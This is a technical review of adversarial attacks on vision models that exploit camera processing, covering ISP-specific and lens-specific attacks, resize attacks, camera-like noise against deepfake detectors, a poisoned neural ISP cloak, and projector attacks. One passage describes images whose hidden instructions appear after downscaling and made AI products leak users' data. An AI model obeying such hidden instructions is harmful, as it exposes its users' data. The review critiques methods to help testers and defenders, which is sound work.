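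$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.38 \times 0.62}{100}} \approx 0.092$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 39 points. The adversarial design probably does lose some of its advantage on camera B, although its raw success rate is higher there. In the test by Wei and colleagues, random noise scored 0% on every camera, so subtracting it leaves the AdvPatch rates unchanged.

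With more than two cameras, the tester can subtract the control's result from the attack's result on each camera, then compare each difference with the average difference across cameras. An interaction measured in percentage points can still be a threshold effect, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the paired confidence scores.

When several cameras are tested, the highest measured rate is usually a little above that camera's true rate, and the lowest a little below, because chance helps decide which cameras end up at the extremes. Before calling one camera especially vulnerable or safe, the tester should photograph the patch with it again in a new session and report that result separately.

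## Attacks made for one camera's processing

An attacker can design an attack to work with one camera's processing and fail with another's. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide altered a RAW photograph of a Japanese spaniel. After one image signal processor (ISP) processed the file, a classifier labelled it "missile" with 95% confidence. When any of three other ISPs processed the same file, the classifier labelled it "Japanese spaniel" with 89% to 95% confidence.

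A laboratory that tested this file on any of those three pipelines would see a correct, confident answer and no sign that the fourth fails. A pass on one camera is therefore weak evidence about another camera with the same model, at least if the attacker can choose which camera to target.

### Imitating an ISP

A hardware ISP is not differentiable, so an attacker would have to estimate the effect of each small change by trial and error. According to the supplement to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, this would take a few thousand trials per image, and each trial took 3 seconds on the equipment. At 3,000 trials per image, the experiment's 1,000 images would have taken more than three months.

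Phan and colleagues instead used a differentiable proxy, adapting a method by Tseng and colleagues. They ran 4,200 RAW photographs through the real ISP and trained a neural network to reproduce the resulting images by minimising the average difference in pixel values. The network's images looked almost the same as the ISP's, but attacks computed through the network often failed on the real ISP.

They blame errors in the proxy's gradients, the slopes that describe how its output changes with its input. A proxy can have very inaccurate slopes even when its output values are nearly right. Suppose the real ISP turns $x$ into $x$, while the proxy turns it into $x + 0.5\sin(4x)$. The proxy's output is never wrong by more than half a brightness level, but its slope varies between −1 and 3, when the true slope is always 1. Where the proxy's slope is negative, the attacker changes the pixel in the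 wrong direction.

Errors of sign are especially harmful with the method used here, projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the RAW file, $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. Every RAW value moves by the same step $\alpha$, up or down, however steep or shallow the slope.

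The first proxy had also learned only from ordinary photographs, which contain none of the small, structured changes that an attack makes. The remedy was a further round of training on the images under attack:

1. Use the first proxy to compute attacks of various strengths on these images.
2. Run the altered RAW files through the real ISP and save the pictures.
3. Continue training the proxy on these new pairs of files and pictures.

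The resulting local proxy imitates the ISP more accurately around those images. On both hardware ISPs, it raised the success rate by more than 12% at every attack strength tested. For up to 90% of images, the classifier's confidence with the proxy was within 0.1 of its confidence with the real ISP.

### Fooling one pipeline and sparing the others

An ordinary attack minimises a single loss, which is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker has chosen. To spare other pipelines, Phan and colleagues added a second part:

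$$\min_{|\delta| \le \epsilon}\; L\big(g(\hat h_A(x+\delta)),\, t\big) + \sum_i L\big(g(\hat h_i(x+\delta)),\, g(h_i(x))\big)$$

$x$ is the RAW file, $g$ the classifier, $t$ the chosen label, $\hat h_A$ the local proxy of the ISP under attack, and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any RAW value. Each $h_i$ is an ISP the attack should spare, and $\hat h_i$ is its proxy. The second part rises when the classifier's confidences on a spared ISP's output move away from their values for the unaltered file, so minimising it keeps the confidences steady as well as the label. Alternating between the two parts, one step on each, worked better than minimising their sum.

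For the experiment, a monitor displayed 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard dataset, and an industrial camera on a tripod photographed them in RAW. Four ISPs then processed the files:

| ISP | Type | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | Hardware | Noise reduction before and after demosaicing, sharpening, local and global tone mapping |
| ARM Mali C71 | Hardware | Noise reduction, shading correction, HDR tone mapping, colour correction |
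| Denoising | Software | White balance, simple demosaicing, bilateral noise filter |
| Plain | Software | White balance, simple demosaicing |

All four used the same copy of ResNet-101, which the researchers had trained further on pictures from the ISPs so that unfamiliar colours would not cause errors. They allowed each RAW value to change by up to 3% of the full range. Under a simple gamma curve, the largest allowed increase raises a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 136 but a dark one from 40 to about 64, so the strength of the same change in the final image depends heavily on the ISP's tone curve.

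### How often the attacks transferred

The table gives the results of the ordinary attack, without the second part of the loss. Bold figures are results on the ISP that the attack was made for.

| Made for | On Myriad 2 | On Mali C71 | On denoising | On plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali C71 | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Denoising | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
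| Plain | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

The bold figures count only images that received the label the attacker had chosen at random, so they are not attack success rates (ASR) in the usual sense. The others are transfer rates, which count any wrong label. That is an easier standard, yet half of them are below 30%. A tester who tried an attack made for the Mali C71 only on the plain ISP would have seen it fail on four out of five images.

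Some of the transferred errors may not depend on the attack's design. The table has no row for random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how many images the classifier would have misclassified after such changes.

The two software ISPs give the most informative comparison because they differ in only one step. Attacks made through the denoising ISP worked on the plain one in 94% of cases, while attacks made through the plain ISP worked on the denoising one in only 40%. Phan and colleagues say that attacks on these two are likely to transfer to each other, but only the first result supports this. They do not explain the difference, which is probably due to the noise filter.

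An attack made through the denoising ISP must still work after the filter smooths it, so it has to rely on shapes that survive smoothing. The plain ISP also keeps those shapes, along with some fine detail that mostly doesn't change the classifier's output. An attack made through the plain ISP can rely on fine detail, which the denoising filter removes.

The filter's settings support this explanation. The bilateral filter's brightness parameter ($\sigma_v$ in the earlier formula) is about 35 levels out of 255. In a flat area, the attack makes neighbouring pixels differ by at most about 16 levels in each colour, so the filter smooths the attack nearly as strongly as an ordinary blur would. Stripes that repeat every four pixels would keep only about 30% of their contrast. The attack still had some effect after filtering, changing the classifier's confidence by more than 0.15 in 67% of cases.

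The explanation is incomplete because the software afterwards shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the paper does not name the resizing filter. If the filter averaged blocks of five or more pixels, it would have removed most of the finest detail from the plain version as well, and the difference between the two directions should have been smaller. A filter that skips pixels would let fine detail through.

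An attack made through heavier processing does not always work on lighter processing. The Mali C71 reduces noise too, but attacks made for it transferred to the plain ISP in only 19% of cases. The Mali C71 also changes tone and colour in ways that the plain ISP does not.

### The effect of the second part of the loss

With both parts of the loss, the attacks remained about as strong on their own ISP but almost stopped working on the others:

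| Made for | On Myriad 2 | On Mali C71 | On denoising | On plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **92.2%** | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mali C71 | 4.8% | **93.8%** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Denoising | 4.7% | 4.5% | **97.3%** | 0.0% |
| Plain | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% | **98.2%** |

Transfer from the denoising ISP to the plain one changed the most, falling from 94.3% to 0.0%. The attacker could separate the two pipelines completely, although they differ by only one noise filter. The remaining errors are all on the hardware ISPs, perhaps because the attacker had to approximate those with a proxy, whereas the software ISPs are differentiable and could be used directly.

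A stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if it produces the chosen label on its own ISP, leaves the label unchanged on every other pipeline, and changes their confidence by no more than 0.15. The attacks met this standard on 88% and 89% of images for the hardware ISPs (the Myriad 2 and Mali C71, respectively) and on 91% and 92% for the software ISPs. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate above 90% for both its ISP and its lens attacks, but its figures for the hardware ISPs are lower.

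The ISPs that the attack spared had all been included in its loss, and Phan and colleagues did not test a fifth ISP. On an ISP that the attacker had not modelled, the attack might transfer at rates closer to those of the ordinary attack.

A defender with access to RAW files could look for these attacks by processing each file with a second ISP and comparing the classifier's answers. Some ordinary photographs would cause false alarms, since the answers differed between two software ISPs on 14% of scenes in the test by Cidon and colleagues. Confident but unrelated answers, such as "missile" and "Japanese spaniel", should be rarer. The check would fail if an attacker knew about it and optimised the attack to fool the classifier with both ISPs.

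### Which part was physical

Phan and colleagues call these "physical ISP" attacks because the ISPs were real hardware. But the monitor showed only unaltered images, and the researchers added the attack to the RAW file after the camera had taken the picture. Lens blur and sensor noise therefore didn't affect the attack, and every change landed on the intended pixel. A real attacker would need to alter the data between the sensor and the ISP, for example by tampering with the camera. The results show that an attack can exploit the differences between ISPs, but not that a printed pattern could do so.

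A separate experiment put the attack in the scene by displaying the altered image on the monitor. The proxy imitated everything from the screen to the finished picture. Both cameras used the Mali C71 and the same type of sensor, so the intended difference was the lens. One had a commercial glass lens from Fujinon, and the other had a simple three-element plastic lens made for the study to a standard design, the Cooke triplet. The two lenses blur light differently, so each weakens details of different sizes.

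| Attack | Made for | Chosen label with that lens | Any wrong label with the other lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fujinon | 96.7% | 41.4% |
| Ordinary | Cooke triplet | 95.9% | 34.3% |
| Two-part loss | Fujinon | 90.7% | 4.5% |
| Two-part loss | Cooke triplet | 91.5% | 5.2% |

The two-part attacks succeeded on 83% and 84% of images by the stricter measure. These results are much better evidence for physical attacks than the ISP experiments, because the pattern had to remain effective after the camera captured and processed it.

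The lenses may differ in more than blur. The plastic lens has twice the focal length of the Fujinon, so from the same distance the screen appears about twice as large on the sensor. The paper gives no distances. If the researchers did not compensate for the difference in size, the two cameras sampled the screen's pixels differently, and some of the separation could come from magnification or moiré.

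The conditions also favoured the attacker, who controlled every pixel of the displayed image. The camera stood still, directly in front of the screen, and the proxy learned that exact arrangement. A printed patch, by contrast, fills only part of a scene and has to work from various distances and angles, and nobody appears to have shown that one can be this selective.

Modelling the camera made attacks far more successful, even when they did not have to leave other cameras unaffected. With the plastic lens and the Mali C71, an attack computed as if the camera did not alter the image produced the chosen label on 0.1% of images. An attack of the same strength that accounted for the camera did so on 95%. The first attack may have caused other wrong labels, so 0.1% probably understates its effect. Still, when an attack made without modelling the camera fails in a test, the failure is weak evidence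 that the camera protects the classifier.

The camera can even strengthen an attack. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that other researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 16 levels per pixel. Published digital attacks of that strength had succeeded in 27% of cases, but the attacks that Phan and colleagues showed on a display succeeded in 58%. The displayed image stayed within 16 levels, but the ISP amplified the changes beyond that limit before they reached the classifier. The classifier therefore received larger changes than it had been trained to resist. Testers can't assume that changes kept within a limit in the scene will still be within it at the model's input.

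### Attacks on the resizing step

Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, altered RAW files so that the finished picture looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when software shrinks it. They criticise the earlier work for ignoring resizing, which is only partly fair, because the experiment in that work included a resizing step.

The attack works because some resizing filters skip pixels. OpenCV's bicubic filter, for example, keeps only one pixel in nine when it shrinks a picture to exactly a third of its width. An attacker who changes only those pixels alters 11% of the picture but controls everything the model receives. Starting from RAW is harder, because demosaicing mixes neighbouring pixels. Li and Chen therefore optimise the RAW file $r$ through the ISP:

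$$\min_{r}\; \frac{1}{N}\,\|h(r_0) - h(r)\|^2 + \frac{c}{N'}\,\|T - S(h(r))\|^2$$

where $r_0$ is the original file, $h$ the ISP, $S$ the resizing step, and $T$ the small picture the attacker wants the model to see. $N$ and $N'$ adjust for the sizes of the two pictures. The first term keeps the full-size picture close to the original, while the second makes the shrunken one resemble $T$. A larger $c$ makes the attack more reliable but easier to notice.

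Li and Chen tested two simple software ISPs and then OpenISP, an open-source pipeline that they treated as a closed one and imitated with a proxy. With $c = 2.5$, the classifier gave the shrunken picture the same label as $T$ every time. This "attack success rate" of 100% does not account for how visible the changes were. With bicubic resizing on OpenISP, the changes for one of the five target pictures exceeded their own limit for a successful attack. They did not test a hardware ISP, which would have been harder for the proxy to imitate.

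The same method fooled several other classifiers, including an online service from Baidu, because it replaces the picture instead of exploiting a weakness in the model. But it depends on the resizing method and the model's input size. Smoothing the RAW data with an average or median filter reduced the success rate to zero, although the classifier still mislabelled some of the smoothed pictures.

A printed pattern could hardly do the same. Each change has to land on particular pixels of the sensor, but the lens spreads every point of the pattern over neighbouring pixels, and a tiny movement of the camera would shift the pattern off the intended ones.

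Attacks that exploit the resizing of uploaded images work on recent systems. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that reveal hidden instructions only after the system shrinks them. The instructions made several AI products, including Google's Gemini CLI, leak users' data. These attacks are also specific to a pipeline, and a Black Hat Europe talk with the same title (2025) covered the use of test patterns to identify vulnerable systems. The attacks didn't involve a camera, but they are a reason to record the resizing method in any test.

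### Camera-like noise against deepfake detectors

Some attackers imitate a camera to make a fake picture look real. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that real photographs carry traces of a sensor and an ISP, while AI-generated images do not. Its method first removes some of the generator's traces with a denoising network. A second network converts the image into an estimate of RAW data, the method adds noise, and the same network runs forwards to produce a finished picture. The paper calls this "physical camouflage", although the whole process is digital.

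On 8,000 generated images from one dataset, the average attack success rate was between 59% and 87% against four detectors. On another dataset, it was between 55% and nearly 100%. The method needs no optimisation for each image and processed 1,000 images in 32 seconds.

It is less clear that resemblance to a camera explains the results. The table compares four versions of the method, all of which include the first denoising step, against one detector, SAFE. The last column is calculated from the paper's image-quality figures.

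| Version | Success rate | Typical change per pixel (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no simulated ISP | 38.4% | 0.6 |
| Simulated ISP only | 39.3% | 0.7 |
| Noise only | 62.7% | 1.6 |
| Noise and simulated ISP | 81.5% | 4.3 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise from 63% to 82% to the realism of the simulated ISP. But the full version also changes the pixels nearly three times as much as noise alone, and a larger change might have fooled the detector even if it didn't resemble a camera's processing. A fair comparison would use noise without the ISP, strong enough to change the pixels as much as the full version does. The table also has no row for untouched images, so some of the 38% in the first row could be fakes that the detector already took for real.

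The simulated noise also bears little resemblance to a real camera's. Zhao and colleagues generate noise that grows with brightness, as in a real sensor, but then limit every change to 0.006. The part of the noise that does not depend on brightness already has a standard deviation of 0.075, so more than 90% of the values would sit at the upper or lower limit, and the noise would be nearly as strong in dark areas as in bright ones. Removing the brightness-dependent part lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

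The paper also claims that noise made for one camera model works across different sensors, but none of its experiments vary the camera. Its results are better evidence that these detectors are easy to disturb than that a particular camera's processing fools them.

### What each attacker needs

In another kind of attack, the attacker tampers with the ISP before it is installed. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained neural ISPs to recognise a cloak with a repeating pattern and replace its wearer with plausible background. In 960 video frames, YOLO11X, then a current detector, found the cloaked person 95% of the time without the attack and never with the two most effective versions of the attack. The compromised networks ran on recorded video rather than inside a surveillance camera, but the cloak was real. A camera with an uncompromised ISP would show the wearer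 normally, and so would the RAW file.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access to the ISP | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, ISP | The RAW file | Can run thousands of files through it | Full |
| Phan and colleagues, lens | A picture in front of the camera | Can take thousands of pictures with the whole camera | Full |
| Li and Chen | The RAW file | Has its code, or can run many files through it | Only the input size and resizing method |
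| Zhao and colleagues | The finished image | None | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | The ISP's training, and clothing | Controls the training, or up to 10% of the training data | None |

An attacker who can buy the same camera can run thousands of files without much difficulty. In the lens experiment, each picture took about 5 seconds, so 4,200 training pictures would take about six hours. Full access to the model is harder to get, unless the model is public.

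Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 transfer experiment on a current model. The closest recent work, by Liu and colleagues, did not test attacks. It put a new neural ISP in front of unchanged robot-control models, and the robots coped much better with poor lighting, both in simulation and in real tasks. This suggests that current models can still be sensitive to the processing in front of them, but it is unknown whether an attack could work through one ISP and not another as reliably as it did with ResNet-101. A repeat should include random changes of the same strength as the attack and at least one ISP that the attacker has not modelled.

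## Building the camera into the attack

An attacker who models the camera can also try to design a pattern that works on cameras the attacker has never seen, rather than a camera-specific one. Testers need such attacks to interpret failures. When an ordinary patch fails on a new camera, the model may be robust, or the patch's designer may have ignored the camera. If an attack that accounts for the camera then succeeds, the model was vulnerable even though the first patch failed.

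If that attack fails too, the evidence that the model is robust is stronger, but the camera simulation may be wrong or the optimisation may have gone badly. To check, the tester can use the same method and camera against a model known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails again, the method is probably at fault.

Anyone who wants to call a model or a defence safe should test it with attacks that have the camera built in. Printing a published patch and photographing it with an installed camera is enough to find out whether that patch works on that camera.

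There are four main ways to allow for the camera:

| Approach | What the attacker needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random image changes (EOT) | Only software | Any processing the attacker did not think to include |
| Learned print-and-photograph translation | A printer, a camera and photographs of prints | Other cameras, lighting and settings |
| ISP proxy with adjustable settings | A simulated ISP and a network trained to imitate it | The lens, the exposure and anything missing from the simulated ISP |
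| Optimisation through a real camera | The camera, and a projector or screen | Other cameras, and losses in printing |

### Random image changes

Expectation over transformation (EOT) accounts for a camera's effects only to the extent that its random changes cover them. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of the changes that attackers commonly use. The entry for "camera parameters" is contrast scaled by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5. The other entries cover geometry, brightness and random noise.

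Newer attacks simulate a longer list of image changes. To make the patches for their own tests, Yuan and Zhang multiplied colour, brightness and contrast by random factors between 0.75 and 1.25, and varied the gamma curve. They also added blur, noise and JPEG compression at qualities from 30 to 100, and lowered the resolution. Each optimisation step averaged over eight altered images.

Even these ranges do not cover every ordinary camera adjustment. Under a simple gamma curve, multiplying pixel values by 0.75 to 1.25 corresponds to exposure changes from about −0.9 to +0.7 stops. In an earlier example, a light patch in the centre of the metered area shifted the exposure by −1.3 stops, which is outside that range.

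Attackers also usually sample each change independently, while in a real camera certain changes occur together. In dim light, for example, a camera uses a longer exposure, higher gain and stronger noise reduction. Independent sampling rarely produces that combination, and it produces many others that no camera would.

EOT also optimises an average, which can hide a failure on one kind of camera. Here are invented success rates for two patches under three sets of camera settings:

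| Patch | Settings 1 | Settings 2 | Settings 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| B | 65% | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

EOT would prefer patch A. An attacker who doesn't know which camera the target uses might prefer B.

### Learning from prints and photographs

An attacker can train a network on examples of what a printer and camera do to a picture, rather than guess. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 200 ordinary images, photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s, and trained a network to turn each digital image into its photograph. They then attacked 102 other images, aiming in each case for the label to which the classifier, Inception v3, gave the lowest probability. They limited the change to any pixel to 30 levels.

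The table shows how many of the photographed prints received the chosen label, so the figures are not attack success rates (ASR) in the usual sense.

| Method | Chosen label |
|---|---|
| No allowance for printing or photography | 0% |
| EOT with rotation, scaling and shifting | 78% |
| EOT on an image translated by the network | 91% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the print | 84% |

The third row improves on the second, but the network probably accounts for less of the improvement than it seems to. A full simulation would optimise $F(p(t(X+\delta)))$, where $p$ is the network, $X$ the image, $\delta$ the attack's changes, $t$ a random transformation and $F$ the classifier, so that the changes go through the simulated printer and camera. Jan and colleagues instead optimised $F(t(p(X)+\delta))$. They passed the clean image through the network first and added the changes afterwards, so the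 optimisation never included the effects of printing and photography on the changes.

They reasoned that an image loses most of its detail the first time someone prints and photographs it, so it should change less the next time. One of their two measures supports this. Structural similarity to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.69 in the first round, then to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42 in the next three. The other measure, mean squared error, rose almost as much in the second and third rounds as in the first.

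The last row of the table is also evidence against accurate simulation as the cause. A perfect network would reproduce the real photograph, but real photographs gave a slightly lower success rate than the network's imitations. With 102 images, the difference could be chance. Jan and colleagues suggest that the network's small distortions removed some of the original object's features, which made the image easier to attack. A second version of the network produced more realistic images but weaker attacks, with a success rate of 85%.

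The attacks carried over to another phone. On a Motorola Moto G5 Plus, the success rate was 90% with the network and 68% with EOT alone. Changing the printer affected the EOT attacks at least as much. Their success rate rose from 78% with the Canon inkjet to 91% with a Xerox laser printer, the same rate the network had achieved with the inkjet. A comparison of attack methods can therefore depend on the printer as much as on the phone.

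Recent attacks on robot-control models use simpler translations that cover only colour. *TRAP* (2026) trains a small network on a printed colour board and its photograph. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) fits a third-order polynomial to a colour chart photographed by the robot's own camera. It then keeps the polynomial fixed and adds random brightness and noise through EOT.

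A cubic polynomial in red, green and blue has at most 20 coefficients for each output colour, so a chart with a few dozen squares is enough to fit one. But it transforms each pixel without using its neighbours, so it cannot represent blur, sharpening or a noise filter. It also builds in the lighting, exposure and white balance from when the camera photographed the chart. If a large patch later shifts the white balance, the polynomial will predict the wrong colours.

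Projector attacks need a similar correction. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) adjusts face-recognition attacks for the resolution and colours of the equipment, and reports that scores fell by only 14% on average between the digital and physical versions. That figure covers the projector and camera together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss each caused.

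### A contest between the patch and the ISP

A translation learned from one camera imitates only that camera. Wei and colleagues wanted a patch for unknown cameras, so they built a differentiable proxy with adjustable settings and searched for the settings that most weakened the patch. The method has four steps:

1. Run images through a software ISP with varied settings, and train a neural network on the resulting 2,270 pairs. The network receives an image and six settings, and learns to produce the image that the ISP would.
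2. Keep the settings fixed. Put the patch through the network, paste the result onto people in ordinary photographs, run the detector, and change the patch to increase the detector's error. Do this for 20 steps.
3. Keep the patch fixed. Change the six settings to reduce the detector's error, again for 20 steps.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the training ends.

In symbols, the method looks for

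$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\Theta}\; L\big(g(\mathrm{paste}(x,\, f(P,\Theta))),\, y\big)$$

where $P$ is the patch, $\Theta$ the six settings, $f$ the proxy, $x$ a photograph, $g$ the detector, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the detector's error. EOT would replace the minimum with an average over random settings.

The six settings control colour, tone and noise reduction. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists their ranges for a later attack by members of the same group. That attack's proxy has the same six settings and number of training pairs.

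| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 64–256 |
| Hue and saturation | 64–256 |
| Gamma | 0.4–2.0 |
| Colour correction | 512–1,024 |
| Spatial noise filter | 0.1–2.0 |
| Non-local means (a filter that averages similar-looking areas) | 1–32 |

In software of this kind, 256 often stands for a gain of 1. If it does here, the settings can only reduce contrast and saturation, which many phones increase.

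The proxy processes the patch before the software pastes it into a photograph, so the person and the background never go through it. Its noise filters work on the patch at its design size of 300 by 300 pixels, but on a person 300 pixels tall, the pasted patch is only about 60 pixels wide. A filter five pixels wide covers less than 2% of the patch's width at the design size and 8% at the pasted size. The proxy therefore probably blurs the pattern less during optimisation than a real noise filter would.

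### Which part of the method helped

To find out what each part contributed, Wei and colleagues also made one patch without the proxy and one with the proxy but random settings. They included all three patches in the six-camera test described earlier. None of the six cameras had contributed to the proxy. The last row of the table, calculated from the mean rates, shows the spread expected from chance alone if the images were independent.

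| Camera | No proxy | Random settings | Adversarial settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Canon | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| iPhone | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Redmi | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Huawei | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Samsung | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| Mean | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 11.0 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Expected from chance (points) | 10.2 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Adding the proxy with random settings made no measurable difference, since 70.0% and 68.3% differ by only two images out of 120. The whole gain appeared when the optimisation chose the settings to weaken the patch. That gain of about 26 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, even if the images within each set of five are strongly correlated.

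The result could still be due to chance in the optimisation, because the test used only one patch of each kind, and two runs of the same method from different starting points can produce patches of different strength. Making and printing, say, five patches with each method would show how much their strength varies.

In the test, the full method had a higher success rate on every camera. The paper presents this result as greater stability across cameras, but the table does not show that. For all three patches, the success rates vary between cameras by about as much as they would by chance. The full method's rates are closer together because they are near 100%, which leaves little room to vary.

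That higher rate may have little to do with cameras. In digital tests on the original images, without a simulated ISP, the detector's average precision was 85.0% without a patch, 52.8% with the patch made without a proxy, 45.5% with the one made with random settings, and 37.7% with the one from the full design. So the contest produced a stronger patch even for images with no added processing. Any contest during the optimisation, such as one against the rotation that most weakens the patch, might have had a similar effect. A patch made that way would be a useful control.

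The earlier JPEG results from Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. Compression made the two weaker patches almost as effective as the full design, presumably because those patches had already brought many people's detection scores close to the threshold.

The patch made without a proxy also weakens the claim that earlier patches failed because their designers ignored the camera. Its designers ignored the camera too, yet it succeeded in 70% of images, compared with 17.5% for AdvPatch. Something else must explain most of that difference. If the earlier patches were made for other detectors and reused unchanged, that alone could explain much of it.

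### Retraining the detector

Wei and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which the detector learns from images that contain the patches. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in the physical test.

| Detector trained on | Patch made without proxy | Patch made with random settings | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| Patch made without proxy | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
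| Patch made with random settings | 5.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Full design | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the effect and lowered average precision on images without patches by at most one percentage point. Training on the patch made without a proxy reduced the full design's success rate to 1.7%, so the defender did not need to model the camera.

But the retrained detectors may have learned to recognise these patches rather than ignore them. Their average precision was 84.0–84.6% on digital images without a patch and 91.6–96.3% on images with one. A patch seems to have made people easier to find, which makes sense if every patch in the training images was on a person. An attacker could also optimise a new patch against the retrained detector, and the paper does not report such a test. The low success rates therefore show protection only against three known patches and others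 like them.

Another defence, SAC, looks for patches and masks them. It raised average precision against the full design from 37.7% to 46.0% in digital images, but did not change any of the three success rates in the photographs.

### What the proxy leaves out

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy omits exposure time, aperture and sensor gain, and say that a complete differentiable camera would be difficult to build. The proxy's six settings also leave out the lens, focus, demosaicing, compression and the merging of several frames. The proxy can therefore help explain failures caused by tone or noise reduction, but not those caused by motion blur in dim light.

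Researchers in robotics have built some of the missing parts. Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, describe a differentiable simulator with settings for aperture, exposure time, gain, focus distance and focal length, which they calibrated against a real camera. It calculates the energy that a pixel collects as

$$E = G\,x\,L\,\frac{C^2}{N^2}\,t\,q$$

where $x$ is the light from that part of the scene, $L$ the strength of the illumination, $C$ the pixel's width, $N$ the f-number, $t$ the exposure time, $q$ the pixel's sensitivity to the colour, and $G$ a constant from the calibration. Because the formula is differentiable, an attacker could search for the exposure time that most weakens a patch, just as the contest searches for a harmful gamma.

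The simulator outputs RAW data, which an ISP proxy could then process, so the two could be combined. The simulator assumes a single ideal lens and leaves out flare, diffraction and colour fringes. Chen and colleagues built it for training robots and did not test any attacks. No published attack appears to use both the simulator and an ISP proxy.

*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the ISP proxy to an attack that projects a pattern onto a person's face to fool face recognition. It first combines the projector's spectrum, the spectrum of sunlight, and the share of each wavelength that skin reflects to calculate how the projected light would look on skin. The ISP proxy then processes the result.

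The simulation's reflectance curve covers only Asian skin. Its colours also come from a standard model of the human eye, while a camera's colour filters respond differently to the same light. The proxy cannot fully correct this, because two mixtures of light that look the same to the eye may give different readings on a sensor. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 review of attacks involving ISPs still gives these two methods as the examples of building an ISP simulation into the optimisation.

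### Optimising through a real camera

An attacker can avoid simulating the camera by using the real one while optimizing the pattern. Biton and colleagues projected a pattern onto an object, photographed the object, ran the detector on the photograph, updated the pattern and repeated the process. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a real camera, so they presumably assumed that a change in the projected pattern causes the same change in the photograph. Errors in that assumption matter less than they would in a simulation, because the next photograph shows the actual effect of the change.

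They did this because their printed patches had failed in the five-object test described earlier. They had made those patches on an industrial printer that cost about $35,000. The table gives the average confidence for each detector.

| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Biton and colleagues attribute much of the loss to printed colours. Their evidence is that 99% of pixel values differed between digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. That comparison includes the effects of the lighting and the camera as well as the printer, and 78% of values differ even between two photographs of an unchanged scene. Measuring the printed colours with a colorimeter, or scanning the print on a calibrated scanner, would isolate the printer's share.

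Learning through the camera worked much better. These are YOLOv3's confidences for four objects, using one lens of the ZED2i stereo camera:

| Object | Printed patch | Projected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car (a model 33 cm long) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The projected and printed patterns differ in more than how they were learned. A projector adds light, and the projected patterns changed the photographs about four times as much as the printed ones did. The largest change a sticker made to any pixel averaged only 49 levels out of 255, which is surprisingly small for a colourful sticker. If the prints were that faint, they would have been weak attacks whatever the camera did.

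The tests also had no control with plain or random light. The brightest projector reduced confidence the most, by a median of 30% compared with 7% for the dimmest, and projections worked best on light-coloured cups. Either a clearer pattern or glare would explain both results. Projecting a shuffled version of the pattern at the same brightness would help to distinguish between these explanations.

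Distance makes the results harder to judge. In separate tests with the model car, the median fall in confidence was under 1% at half a metre, 16% at 1 metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a projection. The table's results for the car and stop sign come from tests at 1.5 metres, so the car at least was close to the limit of detection.

Biton and colleagues learned and tested the patterns with the same ZED2i and did not try another camera. The closest they came was using the ZED2i's second lens, where the patterns seemed to be weaker. They did test other detectors. Patterns made for Faster R-CNN reduced confidence by an average of 52% across five detectors, compared with 39% for digital patches applied digitally. For patterns made for YOLOv3, the figures were 36% and 20%. These results provide no evidence that the patterns would work on another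 camera, because every detector received pictures from the same one.

A pattern that works only on the ZED2i would still threaten a system that uses a ZED2i. To make a pattern for unknown cameras, an attacker could point several cameras at the object and repeatedly update the pattern for whichever camera it works worst on. This would be like the contest with the ISP, but with real cameras instead of simulated settings.

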